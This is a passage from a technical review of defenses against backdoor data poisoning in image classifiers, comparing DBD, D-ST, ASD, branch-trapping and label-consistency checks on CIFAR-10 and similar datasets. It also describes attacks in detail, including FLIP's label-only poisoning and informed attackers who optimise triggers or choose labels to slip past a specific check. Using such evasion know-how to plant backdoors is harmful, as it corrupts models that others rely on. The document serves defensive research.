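Huang and colleagues estimate that SimCLR takes about four times as much computation as standard supervised training, fitting the head about 60% as much, and MixMatch about twice as much. If these estimates are per epoch, DBD's 100 epochs of SimCLR, 10 of fitting the head and 190 of MixMatch take as much computation as 786 supervised epochs, or nearly four ordinary training runs of 200 epochs.

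Other groups measured longer training times. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, timed each stage on CIFAR-10. SimCLR took 8.3 hours, the head just over a minute and MixMatch 4.4 hours. On a 30-class ImageNet subset, the whole process took 62 hours, including 50 for SimCLR. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, used a smaller network on CIFAR-10. Normal training took 18 minutes and DBD took 3.8 hours, 13 times as long.

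### An attacker who knows about the defense

Huang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how DBD works and has the entire clean dataset. The attacker trains his own encoder $g$ with SimCLR, then looks for a trigger that makes poisoned images gather in a new cluster. Writing $T_\delta(x)$ for an image with trigger $\delta$, he solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{x} d\big(g(T_\delta(x)),\, \bar g_\delta\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} d\big(\bar g_\delta,\, \bar g_i\big).$$

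Here $M$ is the number of images to poison, $\bar g_\delta$ is the centre of their feature vectors, $\bar g_i$ is the centre of clean class $i$, and $d$ is the distance between two vectors. The first term pulls the poisoned images together, and the second pushes them away from every clean class. The trigger could cover the whole image and didn't have to be inconspicuous. The attack succeeded 99.70% of the time without a defense and 1.02% of the time with DBD.

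This is a weak test because the attacker optimises the trigger for a finished encoder that the victim never uses. The victim trains a new encoder from a different random start, on data that includes the poison. Huang and colleagues suggest the trigger failed because it didn't carry over to the retrained network. The result therefore shows that one trigger transferred badly, but other triggers could still work on many encoders.

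The objective also leaves out how the encoder learns. The formula fixes $g$, but the victim's encoder depends on $\delta$ because it trains on the poisoned images. An attacker needs a trigger that the encoder will learn during contrastive training, and it may learn one that hardly affects an encoder that has never seen it. To search for such triggers, the attacker would have to retrain the encoder, or approximate its training, after every change to the trigger. The attacker could at least optimise one trigger against several encoders while applying random augmentations.

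The strength of the optimised trigger is also unclear. A trigger that overwrote every pixel would make all poisoned images identical, so any encoder would place them at the same point. A head could then learn to label that point "bird". The low success rate suggests the optimised trigger left much of each image visible. Huang and colleagues report only the final success rate, not whether the poisoned images clustered in the attacker's encoder or in the victim's.

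Poison aimed at the contrastive stage itself, such as a trigger on target-class images alone, would be a harder test.

### What happened when others ran it again

Independent checks are important here because tests of backdoor defenses tend to be narrow. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on such defenses. Over 73% of the defenses were tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet. Few tests included clean-label attacks, and even fewer included attackers who know the defense.

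Three groups reran DBD to compare it with their own methods: Gao and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues, and Chen, Wu and Wang (2022) in *Effective Backdoor Defense by Exploiting Sensitivity of Poisoned Samples*. Wu also co-wrote the DBD paper. The table shows the attack success rate with DBD on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18. The percentages in the headings are the poisoning rates for dirty-label attacks.

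| Attack | Huang and colleagues, 5% | Gao and colleagues, 5% | Chen and colleagues, 10% | Zhu and colleagues, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.96% | 0.8% | 100% | 3.06% |
| Blended | 1.73% | 0.7% | 100% | 3.78% |
| WaNet | 0.39% | 0% | not tested | 0.11% |
| Label-consistent | 0.01% | 0.1% | 99.87% | 14.88% |
| SIG (stripes, clean-label) | not tested | not tested | 99.71% | 1.61% |
| Input-aware (a new trigger for each image) | not tested | 100% | not tested | 17.56% |

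Gao and colleagues reproduced the original results closely, then found an attack that DBD didn't stop. Chen and colleagues found that DBD stopped almost no attacks. The higher poisoning rate alone can't explain this, because Zhu and colleagues got low attack success rates for BadNets and Blended at the same poisoning rate, and Huang and colleagues reported that DBD still worked at 20%. Differences in the code or attack strength seem more likely.

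When Chen and colleagues trained an encoder with SimCLR and fitted a plain head to all the labels, the BadNets attack succeeded only 2.60% of the time. With the full defense it succeeded every time, so in their version the filtering or the fine-tuning must have created the backdoor. They think symmetric cross-entropy failed to separate the poisoned images from the clean ones. The vicious circle described above could then have strengthened the backdoor.

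The defense also failed on other datasets. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, Blended succeeded 99.9% of the time on a set of German traffic signs and 100% of the time on the ImageNet subset. Huang and colleagues had reported a success rate of 0.16% on an ImageNet subset with the same number of classes, poisoning rate and kind of overlay. Both groups chose their 30 classes at random, so the choice of classes may have affected the results.

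Gao and colleagues tested DBD against six attacks on three datasets. Of the 18 attack success rates, 13 were below 1%, four were at least 99.9%, and one was 9.8%. This pattern suggests that fine-tuning either removes almost all of the poisoned labels or lets enough back in to restore the whole attack, since a defense that only weakened the backdoor would probably give more intermediate results.

On CIFAR-100, Zhu and colleagues found that DBD reduced the success rate of BadNets to 0.21% but left Blended at 99.70%, WaNet at 96.07% and SIG at 75.57%. With 10% of the data poisoned, a dirty-label attack adds 5,000 mislabeled images to a target class that has only about 500 correctly labeled ones. Most of the head's training examples for that class then contain the trigger, so if the features retain any usable trace of it, training strongly favors using that trace.

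DBD can also lower accuracy when the training data are not poisoned. In one of Zhu and colleagues' experiments, a smaller network's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 fell from 91.19% to 70.10%. They attribute such losses to discarding the labels of clean images. But DBD discards as many labels when the data are poisoned, and the same network reached 86.94% under BadNets, so one bad run may have contributed to the 70.10% result.

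### Whether the head brings the backdoor back

Gao and colleagues object that DBD fits its head to the whole poisoned dataset, which they say can implant a backdoor even if the contrastive stage has worked. The low attack success rates for plain heads in Huang and colleagues' experiments seem to contradict this, but Chen and colleagues' results support it for triggers that cover the whole image.

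Chen and colleagues' own defense, D-ST, begins by finding labels that it can trust. The defender trains an ordinary supervised network on the poisoned data for a few epochs, then rotates and distorts each training image and measures how far its feature vector moves:

$$\Delta(x) = \|f(x) - f(\tau(x))\|_2^2,$$

where $\tau$ stands for the rotation and distortion. In a backdoored network, the features of a poisoned image depend mostly on the trigger. Rotating the image disturbs the trigger, and the image moves from the trigger cluster back towards its source class. Clean images move much less. D-ST treats the 20% of images that move least as clean, the 5% that move most as poisoned, and the rest as uncertain.

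D-ST then trains a new encoder with contrastive learning. Images that it treats as clean attract others of the same class, as in SupCon, while all the other images attract only their own second view. Finally, it fits a head with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{D_c} \log p_y \;+\; \frac{0.001}{|D_p|}\sum_{D_p} \log p_y .$$

Here $D_c$ is the set of images treated as clean, and $D_p$ is the set treated as poisoned. The second sum has the opposite sign, so the head learns not to predict the listed label for images in $D_p$.

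Chen and colleagues combined several encoders with heads trained in different ways. The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning. A "trusted" head is one fitted with the loss above.

| Encoder | Head | BadNets | Blended | SIG | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | all labels | 2.60% | 99.99% | 99.02% | 10.76% |
| SimCLR | trusted | 1.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 4.88% |
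| SupCon with all labels | all labels | 99.91% | 100% | 99.93% | 98.87% |
| SupCon with all labels | trusted | 0.00% | 0.00% | 99.77% | 98.34% |
| D-ST | trusted | 0.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 6.40% |

The Blended attack is the most informative case because, with a SimCLR encoder, it succeeds either 99.99% of the time or not at all, depending on how the defender fits the head. The encoder must therefore keep enough of the overlay for a head to recognise it, and the classifier has a backdoor only if the head learns to connect that trace with the target class. The encoder keeps hardly any trace of the small BadNets patch.

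This agrees with the earlier estimate that cropping removes a corner patch far more often than an overlay. It also limits what we can conclude from Huang and colleagues' ablation, where they measured 12.19% for Blended with a plain head, compared with 99.99% here. A higher poisoning rate or a stronger overlay could explain the gap. Either way, training a SimCLR encoder without labels doesn't protect it from every trigger.

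The SupCon results also bear on the earlier question of whether contrastive training with false labels mixes triggered images with the clean target class. For BadNets and Blended, a trusted head kept triggered images out of the target class and still classified 93% to 94% of clean images correctly, so the two groups must be separable in the SupCon features. For the clean-label attacks, the same kind of head failed almost completely, which suggests that those triggered images lie close to clean target-class ones.

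A trusted head avoids false labels and also trains against the images in $D_p$. Chen and colleagues found that the attack success rate rose when they left out the training against $D_p$.

### Deciding which labels to trust

Averaged over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, D-ST had a clean accuracy of 91.66% and an attack success rate of 1.21%. A SimCLR encoder with a plain head had an average clean accuracy of 84.65% and an average attack success rate of 45.75%. Training the encoder with some labels therefore recovers most of the accuracy lost in contrastive training, if the labels are correct.

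D-ST finds those labels by relying on the cluster that poisoned images form under supervised training, which DBD tries to prevent. The method needs the features of poisoned images to depend heavily on the trigger, and the trigger to change when the image is rotated. A trigger would probably be harder to find if it looked the same after rotation, or if poisoned images stayed among clean ones even in supervised features.

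Gao and colleagues' adaptively splitting dataset-based defense (ASD) skips the contrastive stage. It starts with ten images per class that the defender knows to be clean and treats the rest as unlabelled. While MixMatch trains the network, ASD gradually adds images to the labelled pool, first those with the lowest loss within each class, then those with the lowest loss overall. Ranking by class at the start keeps the small pool balanced, and switching to the overall ranking later makes it less likely that the target class fills its quota with poisoned images.

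The loss does not reliably separate clean images that are hard to classify from poisoned ones. ASD therefore copies the network, trains the copy for one epoch on all the images with their listed labels, and measures how much each image's loss falls. The loss falls quickly for poisoned images, because the trigger is easy to learn, and slowly for hard clean images. ASD adds the images whose loss falls least to the pool and discards the copy.

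On CIFAR-10, ASD averaged 93.3% clean accuracy and a 1.1% attack success rate over six attacks, compared with 91.5% and 17.0% for DBD in the same tests. ASD took 2.8 hours, while DBD took 12.7. Gao and colleagues also added their last selection method to DBD after ten epochs of fine-tuning. This shortened the fine-tuning stage from 190 epochs to 25 and gave about 91% clean accuracy and a 4% attack success rate.

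ASD depends on clean starting images, which can be a weakness. With up to three poisoned images among them, the attack success rate stayed below 5%. With four, it was 99.9% for Blended and 98.9% for the label-consistent attack, though BadNets and WaNet still failed. A defender who has no clean images from the dataset can start with 100 from ImageNet instead. Doing so kept the attack success rate below 4%.

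Zhu and colleagues found a smaller difference between ASD and DBD. Over ten attacks on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the attack success rate averaged 20.5% with ASD and 21.2% with DBD. Most of the failures came from two newer clean-label attacks, Narcissus and PCBA. Both succeeded more than 92% of the time against ASD, while against DBD Narcissus succeeded 74% of the time and PCBA 87%. On CIFAR-100, Blended succeeded 92.84% of the time against ASD. Choosing labels by their loss therefore doesn't reliably prevent backdoor attacks, even when the head never trains on the whole poisoned set.

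### Giving the trigger its own branch

Zhu and colleagues keep all the labels and try to control which part of the network learns the trigger. Their method, Trapping and Removing, adds a shallow branch alongside the main encoder that connects the image directly to the head. After training, the defender deletes the branch, which ideally removes the backdoor too.

The idea comes from an experiment in which both branches trained on the same poisoned labels and shared a head. After one epoch with BadNets, most poisoned images formed a tight cluster in the shallow branch's features. In the main branch, they were more scattered and often lay near their true classes. Training with labels can therefore produce both arrangements at once. A shallow branch can quickly learn a patch but has trouble learning the more varied features of birds and horses.

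The difference doesn't last, because the main branch eventually learns the trigger too. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues add four terms to the loss. Two push the branches' features and predictions apart for each image. The third keeps each branch away from what the other learned in the previous epoch, and the fourth keeps the shallow branch on its earlier course.

They also weight the branches' predictions separately for each image. If $E_o$ and $E_h$ are the entropies, or uncertainties, of the main and shallow branches' predictions, the main branch gets the weight

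$$w_o = \frac{E_o}{E_o + E_h}.$$

Once the shallow branch has learned some easy clean images and predicts them with high confidence, the main branch gets a larger weight so that it can learn them too. With equal, fixed weights, the BadNets attack still failed, but clean accuracy was only 82.22%, compared with nearly 90% for the full method.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the method averaged 93.44% clean accuracy and a 0.44% attack success rate over the same ten attacks. On CIFAR-100, the averages over five attacks were 74.36% and 0.01%. With the smaller network, training took 27% longer than normal. These results suggest that a defender may not need to withhold labels from the encoder, but they come from the paper that proposed the method.

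The design also seems sensitive to the size of the shallow branch. WaNet succeeded 1.33% of the time when the branch had two blocks of layers, but 81.71% with one block and 80.41% with three. The input-aware attack was similarly sensitive, while BadNets and Blended failed with every size. The proposed remedy is to match the branch to the size of the main network and adjust it when new attacks appear, but a defender who doesn't know the attack can't measure its success rate to guide the adjustment.

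Both Gao and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues also tested their defenses against attackers who knew about them. Gao and colleagues' attacker had a success rate of 1.4%, and the most successful of Zhu and colleagues' three attackers had a rate of 1.90%. As in the DBD test, each attacker optimised the trigger on their own network, and the victim then trained a new one. Both groups attribute the attacks' failure to poor transfer between networks, so these tests have the same weakness as the DBD test.

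Zhu and colleagues also plotted the features of a supervised ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with BadNets. They describe the poisoned and clean images as highly entangled, whereas Huang and colleagues saw the poisoned images form a separate cluster with the same attack, dataset and type of network. In Zhu and colleagues' plots, the poisoned images were clearly isolated only when the network had first been trained on ImageNet. So even when the trigger is a small patch, whether poisoned images form their own cluster under supervised training may depend on how the network was trained, or on how t-SNE projected the features.

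## Checking training labels in a feature space that never saw them

DBD builds a classifier around its self-supervised encoder. A defender can also use such an encoder only to find images whose labels look wrong, remove them, and train any classifier on the rest in the usual way. If the encoder groups images by content, a patched horse labelled "bird" lies among other horses, and its label differs from theirs.

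The simplest score for this disagreement is the share of an image's nearest neighbours that have a different label:

$$d(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in N_k(i)} \mathbb{1}[\tilde y_j \neq \tilde y_i]$$

Here $\tilde y_i$ is the listed label of image $i$, which may be wrong, and $N_k(i)$ is the set of the image's $k$ nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, excluding itself.

Suppose $k = 20$ and the patched horse, labelled "bird", has as neighbours 17 clean horses, two deer and another patched horse labelled "bird". Nineteen of the 20 labels differ from its own, so its score is 0.95. A clean horse with the same neighbours would score 0.15, because only the labels of the two deer and the patched horse differ from its own. A defender who deletes every image with a score above 0.5 would therefore remove the patched horse and keep the clean one.

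The same score fails to detect the false label when triggered images cluster together. Suppose the patched horse's neighbours are 20 patched frogs, trucks and horses, all labelled "bird" like the horse itself. Its score is then 0, the best possible, even though its label is false. The check therefore needs an encoder that spreads triggered images among their source classes.

The check may also need a large $k$, because a small group of patched horses within the horse region could make up all of a patched horse's 20 nearest neighbours but not most of its 2,500 nearest. This may be why Wang and colleagues found that filtering was more accurate with $k$ set to half the class size than with smaller values.

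### Filtering and relabelling

Wang and colleagues used their neighbour vote on SimCLR features to clean a dataset, rejecting every image whose label lost the vote. This left 32 of 1,000 patched images in the training set, enough for the attack to succeed 68.9% of the time.

They therefore added a second step that relabels some of the rejected images. A rejected image gets its neighbours' most common label if that label's share of the vote is higher than the equivalent share for 80% of the accepted images. The defender discards the other rejected images. An image of a horse with the patch, relabelled "horse", teaches the classifier to ignore the patch. With both steps, the attack success rate fell to 4.2%. Relabelling without filtering only reduced it to 79.8%, because every image that missed the threshold kept its false label.

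The paper doesn't report how many patched images got a new label. If the votes on these images were about as one-sided as the votes on accepted images, roughly a fifth of the 968 rejected ones, or about 190, would have passed the threshold. That is about six for every false label still in the data.

Wang and colleagues also tried an "energy" score in place of the vote. It compares an image's feature vector $z$ with those of all training images in each class $c$. Leaving out a term that is the same for every class, the score is

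$$S_c(z) = \log \frac{1}{|I_c|}\sum_{j\in I_c} \exp(z\cdot z_j/\tau),$$

where $I_c$ is the set of other images labelled $c$. The exponential gives close images most of the weight. Because the score is an average, the target class gains nothing from having 1,000 extra poisoned images.

The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 poisoned images, or 5,000 for WaNet.

| Attack | No defense | Neighbour vote | Energy score | DBD |
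|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint chessboard pattern | 99.9% | 2.6% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| BadNets patch | 98.4% | 4.2% | 4.9% | 1.5% |
| Blended patch | 99.9% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| WaNet | 67.6% | 3.6% | 1.3% | 0.7% |

DBD did slightly better here. But when Wang and colleagues increased the number of images with the chessboard pattern, the attack success rate under DBD rose to nearly 100%. Their own method still worked with 10% of the training set poisoned. They attribute DBD's failure to the feedback loop that its repeated filtering can create.

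Cleaning lowers accuracy somewhat even when the dataset isn't poisoned. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 94.45% to about 91.7%, so Wang and colleagues suggest first testing whether a dataset is poisoned.

The triggers in these tests were fairly easy for a self-supervised encoder to ignore. The blended trigger was a 3-by-3 patch rather than an overlay, and the chessboard pattern changed pixel values by only 3 out of 255. Wang and colleagues didn't test a stronger whole-image overlay, which can leave a usable trace in SimCLR features, as the experiments with DBD and D-ST showed.

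Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows their method. This attacker trains his own SimCLR encoder and optimises a patch that moves images towards the centre of the target class, where their false labels would agree with their neighbours' labels. Against the neighbour vote, a 3-by-3 patch succeeded 9.1% of the time, a 7-by-7 patch 11.8% and an 11-by-11 patch 33.4%. The two larger patches did better against the energy score, at 32.3% and 37.9%. Wang and colleagues call their method robust to these attacks, which seems generous because the largest patch covers only 12% of the image and succeeded at least a third of the time. The attacker was also handicapped, because he optimised the patch for a different encoder from the defender's and had to keep it in a corner, where random crops often remove it.

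### A backdoor made only of false labels

The SimCLR encoder in this method ignores the labels but still trains on the triggered images. A public encoder trained on other data avoids both the labels and the triggered images, but it could itself be backdoored. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) starts from that possibility.

Defenses that search a poisoned network's features often fail. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) used a public encoder to find out whether these failures come from the tests the defenses apply or from the features they test. They kept the labels and the tests fixed and changed only the feature space.

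FLIP, an attack that Jha, Hayase and Oh published in 2023, changes only the training labels, so the network never sees the trigger during training. The attacker first trains "expert" networks on an ordinary dirty-label dataset, with the trigger on the images, and records how their weights change. The attacker then searches for labels that would make the weights of a network trained on the clean images change in the same way. This search gives each image a score for every class. An image's margin $s(x_i)$ is the score of its best wrong class minus the score of its true class. The attacker relabels the images with the largest margins, giving each its highest-scoring wrong class.

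Dey and Islam flipped 1,500 CIFAR-10 labels, or 3%. In the dog-to-cat attack, 1,416 of the relabelled images were dogs and 1,499 of the new labels were "cat". The trigger was a faint wave pattern over most of the image. A ResNet-32 trained on the flipped labels classified 94.7% of triggered dogs as cats. In the truck-to-deer attack, it classified 99.7% of triggered trucks as deer. (These rates cover only test images from the source class.)

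Dey and Islam's experiment measures where mislabelled images lie in the feature space, which is what a label check depends on. None of the training images carries a trigger, so the experiment can't show whether poisoned samples form a trigger cluster. Dey and Islam also didn't look at where triggered test images land.

### Changing only the feature space

They compared four feature spaces:

- the last hidden layer of the ResNet-32 trained on the poisoned labels
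- the same layer of a ResNet-32 trained on the correct labels
- the output of DINOv2, a public vision transformer trained without labels on web images, in a small version
- the output of a larger DINOv2

In each space they computed the neighbour score with $k = 20$ and a second score based on class prototypes. A prototype $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of all images labelled $c$, scaled to length 1. With the image's own vector $f_i$ also scaled to length 1, the prototype score is

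$$p(i) = \max_c\, f_i\cdot\mu_c - f_i\cdot\mu_{\tilde y_i}.$$

A dog labelled "cat" with a similarity of 0.7 to the dog prototype and 0.4 to the cat prototype scores 0.3. With its correct label it would score 0, as more than 90% of the training images do. The flipped labels also contaminate the prototypes, since about 23% of the images labelled "cat" in the dog-to-cat attack are not cats. Dey and Islam's preferred version, the trimmed prototype score, therefore recomputes each prototype after dropping the 20% of images furthest from it.

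Two numbers summarise each ranking. AUROC is the probability that a random mislabelled image scores higher than a random correctly labelled one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUPRC averages the share of flagged images that are mislabelled as the defender flags more images, so it depends more on the top of the list. Guessing gives an AUPRC of about 0.03 here.

For dog-to-cat, the neighbour score's AUROC was 0.546 on the poisoned network's features, 0.967 on the small DINOv2's and 0.995 on those of the network trained on correct labels. The AUPRC values show the same pattern for both pairs of classes:

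| Feature space | Neighbour score, truck-to-deer | Neighbour score, dog-to-cat | Trimmed prototype, truck-to-deer | Trimmed prototype, dog-to-cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, poisoned labels | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| DINOv2, small | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| DINOv2, larger | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| ResNet-32, correct labels | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two ResNets have the same design and training images, and differ only in their labels. Supervised training on correct labels gives the best features for this check, so the problem is fitting the false labels, not supervision itself. Cross-entropy pushes the features of a dog image labelled "cat" in the direction of the cat weights until the head predicts "cat", and by then many of the image's neighbours are also labelled "cat".

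The control probably exaggerates how good supervised features are, though. Its network was trained on the correct label of every image under inspection, so its features partly encode those labels. Dey and Islam present it as a bound rather than a defense, since a defender who had the correct labels would have no need to check the training labels. A network trained on correct labels for other pictures of cats and dogs would be a fairer test.

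The DINOv2 result doesn't isolate the effect of training without labels either. DINOv2 is a far larger network, and its features already work well on this kind of picture. A nearest-neighbour classifier using them is 96.3% accurate on CIFAR-10. Dey and Islam call this the first limitation they would raise, and say the useful neighbourhoods may not form for medical scans or satellite images. A SimCLR encoder trained on the same CIFAR-10 images would have been a closer comparison.

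The poisoned network's loss still gives some evidence of which labels were false. When Dey and Islam ranked images by this loss instead of by their neighbours, AUROC rose to 0.757 for dog-to-cat and 0.893 for truck-to-deer. This is still too imprecise to be of much use, because catching 90% of the mislabelled images would mean deleting 29,393 correctly labelled images for dog-to-cat and 14,382 for truck-to-deer. With the trimmed prototype score on DINOv2 features, it would mean deleting 2,082 for dog-to-cat and 69 for truck-to-deer.

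### Tests that ignore the labels

DINOv2's features are better only for tests that compare an image with its label. Activation Clustering splits the images under each label into two clusters without checking whether the label fits them. For the images labelled "cat" in the dog-to-cat attack, its AUROC was 0.903 on the poisoned network's features and 0.122 on DINOv2's.

The poisoned network apparently groups the mislabelled dogs together within the cat class. The neighbour score can therefore fail where Activation Clustering works, because the dogs' neighbours are other dogs labelled "cat". Dey and Islam say the group forms because the network has learned the trigger. But the training images don't contain the trigger, so the group can't simply be a response to it. The dogs' shared appearance and false label may be enough to produce the group.

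The AUROC of 0.122 suggests that the nearly even split on DINOv2 features (48% to 52%) carries information about the poison, although they conclude that it carries none. A random ranking would score about 0.5, and a score this far below that means the method ranked most mislabelled images as less suspicious than correct ones. The split probably separated many of the dogs from the cats, but the method treats the smaller group as the poisoned one, so it flagged the wrong half.

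### What the check costs and what survives it

Dey and Islam then deleted the suspicious images and retrained the ResNet-32 from scratch. They compared their check with SPECTRE, which searches the poisoned network's features. SPECTRE estimates the mean and spread of each class in a way that a few outliers can't easily distort, then removes the images that deviate most. The defender doesn't know which class is the target, so SPECTRE has to delete the same share of every class.

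| Attack and defense | Images deleted | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck-to-deer, none | 0 | 99.7% | 89.5% |
| Truck-to-deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 (20%) | 1.0% | 90.9% |
| Truck-to-deer, trimmed prototype | 2,981 (6%) | 0.2% | 92.2% |
| Dog-to-cat, none | 0 | 94.7% | 89.3% |
| Dog-to-cat, SPECTRE | 10,000 (20%) | 51.3% | 89.1% |
| Dog-to-cat, trimmed prototype | 2,728 (5%) | 24.3% | 91.9% |

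The comparison with SPECTRE seems fair. The FLIP paper recommends SPECTRE as a defence against FLIP and reports 1.7% attack success with 91.5% clean accuracy, close to what Dey and Islam found for truck-to-deer. SPECTRE would need far fewer deletions if it were given the target class. For dog-to-cat, it would then remove 83% of the mislabelled images along with 1,739 correctly labelled ones, roughly competitive with the prototype score.

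The prototype check is also faster than SPECTRE. Running the small DINOv2 over the dataset takes 8% as long as training the ResNet-32. SPECTRE needs a trained network before it can start, so the defender has to train twice.

The check removes the truck-to-deer backdoor, since even a network trained on correct labels classifies 0.1% of triggered trucks as deer. For dog-to-cat, that rate is 6.1%, so part of the remaining 24.3% is ordinary confusion between dogs and cats, but most of it comes from the backdoor. The other two pairs that Dey and Islam tried, car-to-truck and cat-to-dog, also ended at about 24%.

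To see which pairs would be difficult, Dey and Islam calculated the neighbour score each source-class image would have if an attacker relabelled it as the target class. They then counted the images that would score 0.5 or less, meaning that at least half their neighbours already have the target label. The count was 265 for dog-to-cat, 82 for cat-to-dog, 72 for car-to-truck and 0 for truck-to-deer. The check worked completely only for truck-to-deer, the pair with a count of zero, but the count doesn't predict how much of the attack survives. CIFAR-10 has 90 ordered pairs of classes, and 29 of them have a count of zero. Dey and Islam trained networks for only one of the 29.

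The count also leaves out that false labels make one another harder to detect. In the dog-to-cat attack, only 3% of all labels are false, but they fall on 28% of the dogs. A mislabelled dog surrounded entirely by dogs would therefore have five or six neighbours that share its false label, and a score of about 0.7 instead of 1. Near the boundary with the cats, its score could easily drop below 0.5. In the dirty-label attacks on CIFAR-10 discussed earlier, the poison comes from nine classes, so a 5% poisoning rate puts false labels on only about 6% of the horses. An attack that draws on a single source class should therefore be harder for a label check to detect, even when the attacker changes fewer labels overall.

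### When better detection gives a worse model

Most studies of label checks report only a detection score. Dey and Islam deleted the same number of images with each method, then retrained the networks and compared them. All methods used DINOv2 features. One was Confident Learning, a standard tool for finding label errors that compares each label with a classifier's predicted probabilities.

| Method | AUPRC, truck-to-deer | Attack success, truck-to-deer | AUPRC, dog-to-cat | Attack success, dog-to-cat |
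|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour score | 0.614 | 8.6% | 0.348 | 53.6% |
| Confident Learning | 0.584 | 51.3% | 0.353 | 67.3% |
| Prototype score | 0.968 | 0.4% | 0.673 | 23.0% |
| Trimmed prototype score | 0.976 | 0.2% | 0.727 | 25.7% |

For dog-to-cat, Confident Learning had a higher AUROC (0.959) than the trimmed prototype score (0.951), but left attack success 2.6 times as high. AUROC depends on the whole ranking, but deletion removes only the top-ranked images. Even with an AUROC of 0.967, the average mislabelled image ranks below about 1,600 of the 48,500 correctly labelled ones, more than the number of mislabelled images in the dataset.

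AUPRC ranks those two methods correctly, but it isn't enough for choosing a defence. In the truck-to-deer results, the neighbour score and Confident Learning have almost the same AUPRC, yet one leaves 8.6% attack success and the other 51.3%. The methods presumably miss different images, and some false labels matter more to the backdoor than others.

The smaller reversals are less convincing. Trimming the prototypes improved detection for dog-to-cat but raised attack success from 23.0% to 25.7%. The attack success rate with trimming had a standard deviation of 2.5 points over three training runs, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

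### An attacker who avoids the check

Dey and Islam also gave the attacker the defender's encoder and scoring code. He chooses the set $S$ of images to relabel by solving

$$\max_{S}\sum_{i\in S}s(x_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |S|=1500,\quad \text{score}(i)\le t \ \text{ for every } i\in S,$$

where $\text{score}(i)$ is the defender's score for the image with its false label and $t$ is a limit that keeps it inconspicuous. He can't change which wrong label FLIP assigns to an image or retrain the experts to suit the constraint, so a stronger attacker is possible.

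Dey and Islam conclude that the check that works best against an ordinary attacker is the first to fail against an informed one. When the attacker avoided the prototype score for dog-to-cat, the defender's prototype check found only 1.4% of the false labels. The neighbour check, which had done worse in nearly every earlier comparison, found 58.5%. The neighbour score is also harder to avoid, since at the same limit the attacker could place only 5 false labels below it, compared with 579 below the prototype score.

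That is true of detection, but the results from the retrained networks suggest a different conclusion. When the defender used the prototype score to delete 5% of the data, the attack succeeded 24.2% of the time if the attacker hid from the check and 24.3% if he ignored it. To hide, he has to give up his most effective false labels, which cancels out the benefit of having more of them escape deletion. Hiding from the neighbour check made the attack much less successful, at 13.8% compared with 53.6% for an attacker who ignored it. An informed attacker can always choose not to hide, so on these results the prototype score is still the safer choice.

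Switching to a check the attacker hadn't prepared for didn't clearly reduce attack success. When the attacker chose labels to avoid the prototype score, the neighbour check caught 45% of them and the prototype check caught 28%. Attack success was 22.2% with the neighbour check and 24.2% with the prototype check, too close to tell apart with three runs each. Dey and Islam infer that beyond some point, catching more poison stops reducing attack success. They tried only deletion, and relabelling might have a different effect, as it did for Wang and colleagues.

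All of these results come from one dataset, one network design and one trigger. Dey and Islam also tried a small corner patch as the trigger, but their version of that attack succeeded only 32.4% of the time even without a defense, so they drew no conclusions about defenses from it.

### Poison with correct labels

In a clean-label attack, the patched image labelled "bird" does show a bird. An encoder that groups images by content places it among other birds, so its neighbours share its label and its score is close to 0. The better the encoder ignores the trigger, the more ordinary the image looks. *HalluProbe* (2026) notes that methods based on inconsistent labels are less effective against clean-label attacks.

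A neighbour check can still catch clean-label poison if the attacker's changes move the image into another class's region of feature space. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SAGE* with three attacks that use no trigger. The attacks slightly alter training images, which keep their correct labels, to make the network misclassify one chosen picture. Deep k-NN, a neighbour vote like that of Wang and colleagues, caught on average between 19 and 219 of 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, depending on the attack and the size of the changes.

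To find this kind of poison, the defender needs features that preserve the small changes, the opposite of what helps with false labels. Han and colleagues train an encoder on CIFAR-100 with its labels, then freeze it and apply it to CIFAR-10. The defender also needs a few images that someone has already verified, by default two clean images from each class and two poisoned ones. If $G$ is this verified set, $g_j$ is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, and $\kappa$ is a learned scale, a new image gets the score

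$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_{j\in G}\exp(\kappa\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j))\,g_j}{\sum_{j\in G}\exp(\kappa\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j))}.$$

The defender deletes a bird if its score is at least 0.5, which means roughly that it resembles the two poisoned birds more than the clean ones.

The method caught at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images while deleting fewer than 1,000 images. It did less well against four clean-label backdoors. It cut Narcissus's success rate from 91.2% to 13.1%, but an attack that blends its trigger into carefully chosen target-class images still succeeded 46.2% of the time, down from 93.8%. Even two verified poisoned images may also be hard to obtain. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed over 86% of this kind of poison.

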